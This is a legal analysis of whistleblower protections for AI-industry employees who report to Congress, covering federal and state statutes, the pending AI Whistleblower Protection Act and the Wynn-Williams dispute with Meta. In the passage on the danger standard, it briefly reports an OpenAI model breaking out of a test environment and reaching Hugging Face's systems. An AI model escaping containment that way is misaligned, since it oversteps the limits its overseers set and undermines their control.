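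Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him before he had reported anything to the SEC. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which protects disclosures covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, such as reports to managers. The company replied that Dodd-Frank defines a "whistleblower" as someone who gives information to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the company. An employee who has not reported to the SEC cannot sue under Dodd-Frank's retaliation provision, even if she has reported to someone else.

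The ruling also applies to reports to Congress. An employee of a listed company who tells only a senator about fraud may be able to use Sarbanes-Oxley but cannot use Dodd-Frank. If she reports to the SEC first, she may be able to use both. SEC rules now require that report to be in writing.

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to employers generally, so it can protect staff at an unlisted company who report a securities violation to the SEC. But Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect them for talking to a senator, so Dodd-Frank may not either. A company that learned of both disclosures could argue that it had punished the employee for talking to the senator, not for reporting to the SEC.

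### Which states count Congress as a recipient

State laws can cover unlisted companies and employees with no connection to a government contract. Whether a state law protects a report to Congress depends on how it defines the recipients of protected reports.

| Law | Subject of the report | Does Congress count? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Labor Law 740 | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes, including its members and employees | Try to tell a supervisor first, with exceptions; sue within two years |
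| New Jersey Conscientious Employee Protection Act | A violation of law, fraud or crime | Yes, including its members and employees | Give a supervisor written notice first, with exceptions; sue within one year |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A violation of law or regulation | Yes, if it is conducting an inquiry; otherwise uncertain | Sue within three years |
| California SB 53 | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the act | Uncertain | Only certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced models |

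New York's definition of a "public body" begins with the United States Congress and includes "any member or employee thereof", so it covers the aides that the federal laws leave out. New Jersey's definition is nearly the same, but its law does not protect reports to a public body about dangers that break no law. Both states normally require the employee to tell the company before going outside it. In New York she can skip this step if, for example, she reasonably believes the public is in imminent and serious danger, or that her supervisor would destroy evidence.

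California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects employees who give information to "a government or law enforcement agency". It separately protects giving information to, or testifying before, a public body that is conducting "an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". The second description fits a Senate committee holding hearings on AI well, but not a senator's office that has only taken an employee's call. Calling that office a government agency also stretches the ordinary meaning of the term. Protection for the same report might therefore depend on whether a committee had already opened an inquiry.

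SB 53, California's new AI law, protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to "a federal authority", or to people with suitable authority inside the company. The act does not define "a federal authority". An employee could argue that the phrase covers Congress, because Congress is a federal institution with power to investigate and California's legislature chose a broader word than the "agency" in section 1102.5. The company could reply that "authority" usually means a body that enforces the law, and that a legislature that wants to include Congress can name it, as New York's and New Jersey's did. The employee's reading seems to suit the act's purpose better, but she would have to risk reporting to Congress before a court settled the question. She could avoid that risk by also sending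 her report to the attorney general.

SB 53 is also narrow in subject matter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises its threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It notes that courts have never required a catastrophe before an employee may report a "substantial and specific danger" under federal law. But SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the act, and these reports have no such threshold. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee could report her company for ignoring its framework.

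Most state laws protect only reports of violations. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, though Illinois is another. The federal contractor laws protect warnings of danger by private employees throughout the country if the employer holds a qualifying contract.

### An engineer reports a skipped test

Suppose an engineer works for an unlisted AI laboratory with a Defense Department contract. She learns that her team skipped a required safety test on a model for the military, and she reports this to a senator's aide. The laboratory finds out and fires her.

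Sarbanes-Oxley probably does not protect her, because her employer is unlisted. Dodd-Frank does not protect her, because she never reported to the SEC. The rail, nuclear, tax and money-laundering laws do not cover the subject of her disclosure. Her best federal claim is under the defense contractor law, but it has several problems she may not have considered when she made the call.

#### Does the laboratory have a "contract"?

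In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, which the company called a "prototype other transaction agreement". The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reports that all four companies received awards in this form, outside the standard procurement rules. The statute that authorises such agreements describes them as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants". A company could therefore argue that it is neither a contractor nor a grantee under the whistleblower law. The engineer could answer that the law defines a contract very broadly, and that Congress is unlikely to have meant to remove protection when it gave the Pentagon a faster way to buy things.

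She may not need to win that argument. If the laboratory also has an ordinary defense contract, or subcontracts for a company that has one, the law covers its employees. An ordinary contract with a civilian agency could bring in the civilian law. An engineer may not know which kinds of agreement her employer has signed, and press reports tend to call them all contracts.

#### Who required the test?

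If a federal regulation required the test, skipping it may be a violation "related to" the contract, which the law covers. If only the contract required it, skipping it might breach the contract without breaking the law. The engineer would then have a stronger case if she could show gross mismanagement, or that the laboratory had asked for payment while claiming to have done the test. Such a false claim could be fraud under the False Claims Act, which has its own ban on retaliation for "efforts to stop" such fraud and does not list recipients.

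If only the laboratory's internal policy required the test, she would have to rely on the danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case under the civil servants' law, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It ruled for a police chief who had warned that fewer patrols were leading to more accidents on a particular road. By that standard, "we skipped a safety test" is weak. It would be much stronger if the engineer added that the test was for whether the system mistakes ambulances for military vehicles, and that units will start using it next month. She should give the aide such details unless they are classified. The contractor laws create no right to disclose classified information.

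#### Does a senator's aide count?

The defense law protects a report to "a Member of Congress or a representative of a committee of Congress". An aide on a committee's staff clearly qualifies as its representative, but an aide in the senator's personal office does not fit either phrase exactly. The Recovery Act of 2009 listed a member of Congress among other recipients and added "or their representatives", so the laboratory could argue that Congress deliberately covered fewer people in the defense law.

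The engineer could reasonably reply that senators receive most of their information through aides, and that in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) the Supreme Court treated an aide as the senator's "alter ego" when it applied the Speech or Debate Clause. If the aide passed the report on, the engineer could also argue that she had disclosed it to the senator. Addressing a written report to the senator by name, or asking for committee staff to join the call, would still be safer.

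#### Who decides her complaint?

She has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. The department's procurement rules (*Subpart 203.9*) require her to identify the "violation of law, rule, or regulation" behind her disclosure. But the law also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, and someone who gave such a warning and files without a lawyer might wrongly conclude that she has no case.

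After the investigation, the head of the agency decides whether to order the laboratory to reinstate her. The agency is also the laboratory's customer, and its officials may have been in a hurry to get the model. The law partly addresses this conflict of interest by forbidding a reprisal even when a defense official asked for it, unless the official gave a binding order within his authority. She can also take the case to court if the agency refuses to help, and a judge and jury would consider it afresh.

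The defense law has a large exception for intelligence work. The National Security Agency is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so the engineer could not use this law for a disclosure about work her laboratory did for the agency.

#### Where does she work?

New York law covers disclosures to an employee of Congress, such as the aide, and disclosures about a substantial and specific danger, whether or not the laboratory has a government contract. But the insider would normally have had to tell a supervisor first. New Jersey law also covers disclosures to the aide, but the insider would need to report a violation, fraud or a crime.

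In California, section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed that skipping the test broke a law or regulation, and even then it might not cover the call to the aide. SB 53 would cover her if her job was to assess critical safety risks and the laboratory was developing one of the most advanced models. If the test was part of a large developer's published framework, skipping it could violate the act. If she relied on the danger instead, it would have to meet the high threshold for catastrophic risk, and SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A laboratory that built a model for the military would probably rely on that exclusion.

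#### What if the senator writes to the laboratory?

In November 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. A letter from the senator about such work could therefore alert the White House, which the engineer may not expect. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A laboratory that disobeys could lose its contract, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful".

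The order does not mention employees, and National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that the order leaves the contractor whistleblower laws in place. The engineer can still speak to Congress without first telling the White House. But a letter with details that only her team knew could let the company identify her, and the order requires the company to tell officials that it has received a request. She could ask the aide to request a broad set of testing records, which would be less likely to expose her than a question about one missing test.

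## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give AI workers a federal right to report to Congress, whatever state they work in and whether or not their employer is publicly traded or has a government contract. The ten-page bill defines its terms, bans retaliation and sets rules for enforcing the ban.

### Whom the bill covers

The bill protects employees and independent contractors, both current and former. Their employer can be any person or business engaged in commerce that pays them for work, even if it does not develop AI. A hospital technician who reports a dangerous diagnostic system could qualify, as could a researcher at OpenAI.

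The bill would not protect people who work without pay. Sayidali and colleagues object that AI companies rely on outside researchers, including academics they do not pay, to probe their models. The bill would not stop a company from closing the account of one who finds something embarrassing. Directors may also fall outside the bill, because someone who only sits on a board, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI, is usually neither an employee nor a contractor.

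### What they can report

A protected report must concern an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system. William Saunders's testimony that hundreds of OpenAI employees could have stolen GPT-4 closely fits this definition, and he would not have needed to show that anyone had taken the model. The system must be at least comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so poor security around an old model would not count.

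An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or regulation connected with developing, deploying or using AI. Breaches of state law do not count, so an employee who told a senator that her company had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, would need another basis for protection.

An AI violation can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This definition would protect some warnings about conduct that no law forbids, as the witnesses at the September 2024 hearing had wanted.

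This provision requires the report to concern the company's failure to respond to a danger, although Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting employees who disclose the danger. Suppose a tester finds that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, she emails her manager that afternoon, and he fires her that evening. The company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond, so she had no failure to report. Congress could remove this argument by protecting reports of the danger itself, as the federal contractor laws do.

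As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee needs only a reasonable belief that what she reports is a vulnerability or a violation.

### Where they can report it

The bill protects reports to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", the same words as in Sarbanes-Oxley. It also protects reports to the Attorney General, "the appropriate regulatory official" and any regulatory or law enforcement agency. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the agency to be federal, but this bill does not, so a report to a state's attorney general may qualify too. An employee can choose any of these recipients without trying another first. The list does not include journalists or the general public.

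A separate clause protects anyone who testifies in or assists a congressional investigation. An insider who began with a private call to Congress could therefore later give a transcribed interview or testify at a public hearing without losing protection.

The bill also covers reports inside the company, to a supervisor or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. Many insiders raise a concern at work long before they think of going to Congress, and a company can punish them at that stage. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. If the bill had been law and her objections had met its definitions, she could have challenged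 that explanation under Sarbanes-Oxley's burden of proof.

### Bringing a claim

An employee who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Labor Department. The department would follow the procedure in the aviation whistleblower law, including the contributing-factor test that Sarbanes-Oxley also borrows. The bill does not extend that procedure's 90-day deadline for filing a complaint, which is half the 180 days allowed under Sarbanes-Oxley.

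The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year limit, but that limit applies only to court cases. An employee can go to court only after complaining to the department and waiting 180 days without a final decision. An employee who relied on the six-year figure and waited more than six months to complain to the department could lose her claim.

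One large advantage of the aviation procedure for employees is that, if the department's investigators find in an employee's favour, the department can order the company to take her back while the company contests the finding. If the case reaches court, either side can have a jury trial.

An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The department or the court can add "any other appropriate remedy". The doubled pay is more than Sarbanes-Oxley provides, but it may still be much less than the equity that an AI researcher such as Daniel Kokotajlo stands to lose.

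Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether a court would treat the loss of equity as retaliation under the bill or dismiss the value of an unlisted company's shares as speculative. Employees of unlisted companies often depend on the company to arrange share sales, which gives it another way to pressure them. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding one sentence that names the cancellation of equity as a form of retaliation.

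No contract, company policy or condition of employment can waive the rights in the bill. An employer also cannot require a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief.

### What would change for the engineer

Under the Act, the engineer who told a senator's aide about a skipped test would have a simpler case. She would not need to know whether her laboratory had an ordinary contract or a prototype agreement with the Defense Department. Her complaint would go to the Labor Department instead of the Defense Department, which is the laboratory's customer. The laboratory also could not force her into arbitration.

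Her report would still have to fit the bill's definitions. If a federal regulation required the test, skipping it would be an AI violation. If only the contract or the laboratory's own policy required it, she would probably have to point to a specific danger that the laboratory had failed to address. The bill does not mention congressional aides, so it is unclear whether her call to one would count. She would have 90 days to file a complaint under the bill, compared with three years under the defense contractor law. The bill does not repeal that law, so she could still use it.

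### Four attempts to pass it

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His office quoted him in *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* as saying that AI whistleblowers had already come to him. According to MeriTalk, two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, would lead the House version, which became H.R. 3460.

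The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's official record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley chaired a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a vote on his own bill. Twenty-two groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. More than a year after the referral, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, still showed no further action.

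In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to use amendment 6115 to add nearly the same protections to the annual defense authorization bill. Congress treats that bill as one it has to pass, so Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment strengthened the proposal by covering them.

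Filing an amendment takes little support. The Congressional Record for 24 June 2026 lists some 90 amendments to the defense bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators can take it up later but do not have to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were still pressing in November to add export controls on AI chips to the bill. It is not clear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment.

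In the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Sayidali and colleagues report that it contained its own whistleblower protections, which they rate below Grassley's. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) write in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the draft would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents.

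For three years, the draft would override state laws on AI model development, including SB 53, California's frontier safety law. It would leave laws of general application in place. An insider in California might lose SB 53's protection and keep only that of the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations but not of dangers. It therefore matters whether Congress enacts the federal whistleblower provisions together with the override.

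The sponsors divided the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package had cleared the House Science Committee but not reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors put the safety rules for the most powerful models in another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena does not mention which bill, if any, includes the whistleblower provisions. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

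In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The Legal 500, which reported the attempt, did not say who objected or why. Senators may object because they oppose a bill, want the committee to examine it first, or want something in return, so the failure is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote.

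Passage that month would not have produced a law quickly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House was due to leave after the week of 14 September and not return until after the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson had also said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

The Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on 5 November. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues. Most legislation needs 60 votes there to end debate, so a new version would still need Republican support, and Grassley's sponsorship suggests it could find some.

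### Is the danger standard too vague?

A company could object that "substantial and specific danger" does not make clear which disclosures are protected. AI researchers disagree widely about which risks are real, and an employee who lost an argument over a product launch could describe the product as dangerous. The company might then hesitate to dismiss her for poor work, because she could claim it was punishing her for the warning.

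Sayidali and colleagues reply that the standard has protected federal whistleblowers for decades. A court also showed how to apply it in *Chambers*, the police chief's case, by weighing how likely, imminent and serious the harm was.

The word "specific" would exclude many warnings about AI. Saunders, for example, forecast catastrophically dangerous AI without naming a particular system or failure that would cause the harm, so the forecast would probably not qualify on its own. Sayidali and colleagues offer a better candidate. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had spotted the weakness in the test environment beforehand could have described how the harm would occur and whom it might affect.

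The method from *Chambers* is harder to apply to AI, though. The police chief could point to accidents that were already happening, but an engineer who fears a model will help someone make a biological weapon may have only test results and her own judgement. The reasonable-belief rule helps her, because expert disagreement does not make her view unreasonable.

The companies' complaint about the word "appropriately" is stronger. The civil servants' law protects disclosures of evidence of a danger, but this bill would also make a court consider whether the company's response was good enough. For example, a court might have to decide whether delaying a release by two weeks was enough when the safety team wanted two months. The older cases give judges little help with that question. Protecting reports of the danger itself would spare the courts this question and help a tester who reports a danger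 on the day she finds it.

### Trade secrets

An AI company's engineer who explains a danger to a Senate office may have to reveal some of the company's valuable secrets. The office could share or publish them, and the Speech or Debate Clause would limit the company's power to sue. The bill has no rules on how Congress should handle what it receives, and a company could reasonably want such rules.

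Grassley said in an interview that the bill would not upend non-disclosure agreements or end companies' right to confidentiality, but he also called agreements that keep people from telling Congress about wrongdoing "a violation of free speech". The two statements are compatible if a company can still enforce its agreement against an employee who gives secrets to a competitor or a newspaper, but not against one who makes a protected report to Congress.

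The bill bars contracts from waiving its protections. It also forbids discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment", which could include suing a former employee for reporting, but it does not expressly give the employee immunity from such a suit.

The Act also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that an employee who disclosed a trade secret acted unlawfully and so has no protection. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would defeat that argument if the employee confidentially reported a suspected violation of law, but perhaps not if the employee warned about a danger that broke no law. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

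The bill helps employees only after they have spoken, and even an unenforceable non-disclosure agreement can keep them quiet. Sayidali and colleagues cite a Government Accountability Office report which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know that a court would refuse to enforce them.

Securities law addresses silencing agreements earlier, through an SEC rule that makes it a violation to impose one, whether or not it silences anyone. The commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want the same approach for AI. Congress would have to choose an agency to enforce it, since the bill gives the Labor Department a role only after an employee complains of retaliation.

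### Broken safety promises

AI companies publish policies on how they will test their models and when they will hold them back. The bill does not mention these policies, and breaking one is not in itself a violation of federal law. An employee might still have a case if the company deceived customers or investors about what it was doing, because that could violate consumer protection or securities law.

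Otherwise the whistleblower would have to rely on the danger standard, which fits badly when the company has broken a promise to test. Companies test models to find out whether they are dangerous, so an employee who wants to report a skipped test may have no evidence of a specific danger.

One argument for leaving the policies out is that companies might write vaguer policies, or none, if every departure from a voluntary policy could support a legal claim. SB 53 avoids that problem by legally requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. A similar federal duty would bring reports of such departures within Grassley's bill without changing its definitions. The Great American AI Act could create that duty if it required compliance as well as publication.

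### Rewards and anonymity

The bill offers no reward for reporting, as The Legal 500 points out. The SEC's programme offers rewards, and people outside a company can qualify for them. A reward could matter to an insider with millions in equity at stake, since the bill's remedies at best restore what she lost and double her back pay.

The SEC pays whistleblower rewards out of the penalties it collects. A warning about a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty, so to reward one, Congress would have to find the money elsewhere and decide how much the warning was worth. Under the False Claims Act, an insider who can show that her company defrauded the government may already be able to claim a share of the money recovered.

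The bill also has no procedure for anonymous reports. An employee could contact a congressional office without giving her name, but anonymity could make retaliation harder to prove, as it could under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she filed a retaliation complaint, the Labor Department would have to notify everyone named in it, including her employer.

Passing the bill might still help protect an insider's identity in the House, because it would bring many AI workers' reports within the "protected whistleblowing" that the House's confidentiality rule covers.

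### No duty on Congress to act

The bill imposes obligations only on employers and the Labor Department, so a senator's office could ignore a detailed warning about a model. An employee who sent such a warning and kept her job would have no grounds for a complaint.

A legal duty to investigate would be hard to write. Congressional offices receive many weak or mistaken allegations, and the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules of procedure, so a future House or Senate could probably drop the duty. A more modest rule could require committees to acknowledge a report and tell the sender whether they plan to pursue it. Each chamber could adopt that rule without waiting for the bill to pass. The employee would then know when to try another committee or a regulator, where the bill would also protect her.

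## Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company, now called Meta, dismissed her in August 2017. She then signed an agreement not to criticise it. On 9 April 2025 she testified about Meta before a Senate subcommittee, four weeks after an arbitrator ordered her to stop making critical comments. An AI researcher who has signed similar terms would face the same question of whether testifying to Congress protects a witness from a contract claim.

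### The agreement and the arbitrator's order

*Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) describes terms that barred Wynn-Williams from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta or its officers. Under the same terms, Meta promised not to make such comments about her, and disputes would go to private arbitration.

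Wynn-Williams says she had no reasonable alternative to signing. In her *Complaint* (2026), she alleges that the company would not otherwise reimburse more than $300,000 in business expenses or let her keep health cover for herself and her two children. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyers told a court she had agreed to arbitrate when she accepted a $780,000 payout. The size of that payout may make her claim of duress harder to prove.

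Wynn-Williams filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC in April 2024 and another with the Justice Department in March 2025. On 6 March 2025, Meta threatened the publishers of her memoir, *Careless People*, with a defamation claim. On 7 March it began an emergency arbitration based entirely on the non-disparagement clause, and the book came out on 11 March. A claim under the clause suited Meta better because truth is a defence to defamation but generally not to breaking a promise not to criticise.

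KQED reported that the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta would probably win its contract claim. He also found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 12 March he ordered Wynn-Williams not to promote the book or make critical comments about Meta, and to retract earlier ones as far as she could. He could not stop the publishers from selling the book, because they had not signed the agreement.

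Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing, and says Meta sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years. Meta called the book's allegations false and told KQED that it had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

### Whether the order reached Congress

Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to lift the order. He refused on 31 March and, according to her motion, suggested that she could not hold "informal discussions with legislators" in the United States and Europe. He reasoned that nothing would stop the legislators or their aides from repeating her allegations in public.

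This would block the usual way of approaching Congress, since most disclosures begin with a private call to staff. Gowen's objection applies to every such call, because an aide can always repeat what a source says. But an arbitrator's view does not bind courts or other arbitrators, and the word "informal" did not rule out formal testimony.

Nine days later, she testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Josh Hawley chaired. Her motion does not mention a subpoena. It describes several events for which Meta later sought sanctions, but the Senate hearing is not one of them. Meta may have accepted that she could testify, or decided that punishing a Senate witness would do it too much political harm.

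Senators wrote to Meta on 14 April about its "efforts to silence whistleblowers", and Senator Charles Grassley wrote on 13 May about alleged retaliation against Wynn-Williams. In a letter to Grassley dated the same day, Meta's deputy general counsel repeated the company's criticisms of her. On Gowen's reading, Meta could give a senator its account of her by letter, but she could not respond in a private call. Her publisher, Pan Macmillan, says in *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* that the order also kept her from engaging with the British Parliament in any way.

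### The case since the hearing

In March 2026 Meta asked a second arbitrator to penalise Wynn-Williams for appearances at events in Britain. It wanted $1,500 for each alleged violation, its legal fees and any income she had earned from the events. In its main claim it is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach of the non-disparagement clause, and other damages.

Wynn-Williams says she never mentioned Meta or the book at these events. In May she sat silently through a panel at the Hay literary festival in Wales because she feared Meta would use anything she said against her. Meta sought further penalties for that appearance, arguing that the publicity had increased sales of the book.

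On 25 June she sued in a California federal court, arguing that the arbitrator's order was invalid (Ortutay, 2026). Meta called the lawsuit an attempt to get around the arbitration she had agreed to (CzechCrunch, *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga*). On 4 September the judge ruled that she had waived her challenge to the order by taking part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October.

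Wynn-Williams had also invoked a 2022 law that lets people who allege sexual harassment refuse arbitration they agreed to before the dispute arose. She says her supervisor harassed her. Meta says an investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded. On 10 November, in a case against SpaceX, a federal appeals court read the law broadly. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit*, retaliation claims tied to alleged harassment can keep a whole case out of arbitration. The ruling may help her argue that the law covers her dispute, but it does not obviously help her against the finding that she sued too late.

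An AI insider in the same position should get advice on going to court as soon as the company starts arbitration. An insider who defends the arbitration first and sues later may lose the chance to have a judge consider the contract.

### How Congress enforces a subpoena

After the chair approves a subpoena, with any consent the committee's rules require, staff or a US marshal delivers it. The subpoena sets a date and describes the testimony or documents the committee wants. The witness's lawyer often negotiates over the date and the scope of the request.

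If the witness refuses to comply, the committee can vote to recommend contempt, and the full chamber then votes. Under 2 U.S.C. 192, refusal is a misdemeanour that carries one to twelve months in jail and a fine. The case goes to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, and the Justice Department may decline to prosecute.

The Senate can instead ask a federal court to order the witness to comply, and a witness who disobeyed that order would be in contempt of court. In 2016 senators voted 96 to 0 to use this procedure against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website. The House has no matching statute, but it has authorised its own lawsuits. Each chamber also has an inherent power to arrest and detain a witness, which neither has used since the 1930s.

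### Why compelled testimony is safest

A non-disclosure agreement does not excuse an employee from complying with a subpoena. If the company later sues her for complying, the subpoena helps her defense, because courts do not enforce a private promise to disobey a lawful order. Many confidentiality agreements also allow disclosures "required by law", which should cover her answers to a subpoena.

Meta would also have trouble stopping the committee. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause barred a suit to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena. An arbitrator has even less power to interfere, because an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' contract, which Congress has not signed.

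The protection covers only what the witness is compelled to disclose. If a committee asks about a model's biological-weapons tests and she also describes an unrelated product, the second part is voluntary, as is handing over files that the subpoena does not request. A subpoena also does not excuse how she obtained a document, so a company could still sue over files she copied without permission before it was issued.

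Congress also has no practical way to compel a foreign national who stays outside the United States. A foreign engineer in an AI company's London office might want a subpoena for protection, but it would have no legal force until she entered the United States.

### What a friendly subpoena adds

A "friendly subpoena" has the same legal force as one that a witness resists. The committee and the witness's lawyer can agree on its wording beforehand, so it covers the subjects and documents she expects to discuss. The subpoena then gives her a written record that the law required her to disclose them.

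The company might argue that she spoke voluntarily because she arranged the subpoena herself. That argument is weak against her testimony, because she is legally required to appear even if she is willing. It is stronger against anything confidential she told staff while arranging the subpoena.

### Defences for a voluntary witness

A witness who accepts an invitation to testify has no legal order compelling her to do so. She can argue that enforcing the contract would violate public policy. The court must then weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the information. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court stopped a drug company from enforcing settlement terms that forbade employees to talk to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law.

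The same reasoning could apply to Congress, which needs information from insiders to write laws. A company would reply that the commission relies on employees coming forward, whereas a committee can issue a subpoena. That reply is less convincing when the committee doesn't know there is anything to ask about, or when the information would go to members of the minority, who usually cannot issue subpoenas. It is hard to predict whether this argument would succeed, and the witness bears the risk of testing it.

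California has a more specific rule for contracts made since the start of 2019. Section 1670.11 of its Civil Code voids a term that waives a person's right to testify in a legislative proceeding about alleged crimes or sexual harassment by the other party. The rule applies only if the person has received a subpoena, a court order or a written request from an agency or "the legislature". It does not cover Wynn-Williams's agreement, which dates from 2017, or testimony about a model that is dangerous but lawful. A court might also read "the legislature" to mean only California's. An insider should still ask the committee to request the testimony in writing, which takes the committee almost no effort.

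The agreement may contain an exception for testimony or for reports to the government, but an exception for "government agencies" may not cover Congress, and one for "legal process" may not cover an invitation to testify. OpenAI's old exit agreements show that departing employees can face pressure to accept broad restrictions. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's ban on waivers would help a voluntary witness whose report met the bill's definitions.

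#### Protection from defamation suits

Under the common-law rule in most states, a company cannot win a defamation suit over what a witness says in a legislative proceeding, as long as the statement has some relation to the subject of the proceeding. This privilege is absolute, so it applies even if the company claims that the witness lied out of malice. The witness could still be prosecuted for lying to Congress.

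The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends the privilege to communications "preliminary to the proceeding". A preparatory interview with committee staff should qualify, but a first call to an office with no hearing planned may not. A court might then protect the caller only if she spoke without malice. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a man who had written to the president about a candidate for office, even though he was using his constitutional right to petition.

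The privilege may also fail against a contract claim. In *Wentland v. Wass* (2005), a California appeals court let a party sue for breach of contract over statements in court papers, even though the state's privilege would normally protect them from a defamation suit. The privilege for legislative testimony is in the same section of California law. A company that expects to lose a defamation case can therefore rely on the contract, as Meta did.

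### Trade secrets

The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), can cover test results, training methods or details of a model's design. It applies only to confidential reports of a suspected violation of law, made to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official.

Suppose an engineer has test results showing that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen. If the company has broken no law, the section does not protect her when she sends them to a senator. But if the company told investors that the model gave no useful help in the same test, she can report suspected fraud. The suspected violation need not be federal, so a breach of SB 53 should count, and she could use the immunity to report confidentially that a large developer had ignored its published safety framework.

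#### Is a member of Congress a "government official"?

The section does not define the term. In ordinary English a senator is a federal government official, and the federal bribery law expressly includes members of Congress in its definition of "public official". The section covers officials who investigate as well as those who receive reports, and committees routinely investigate possible violations of law.

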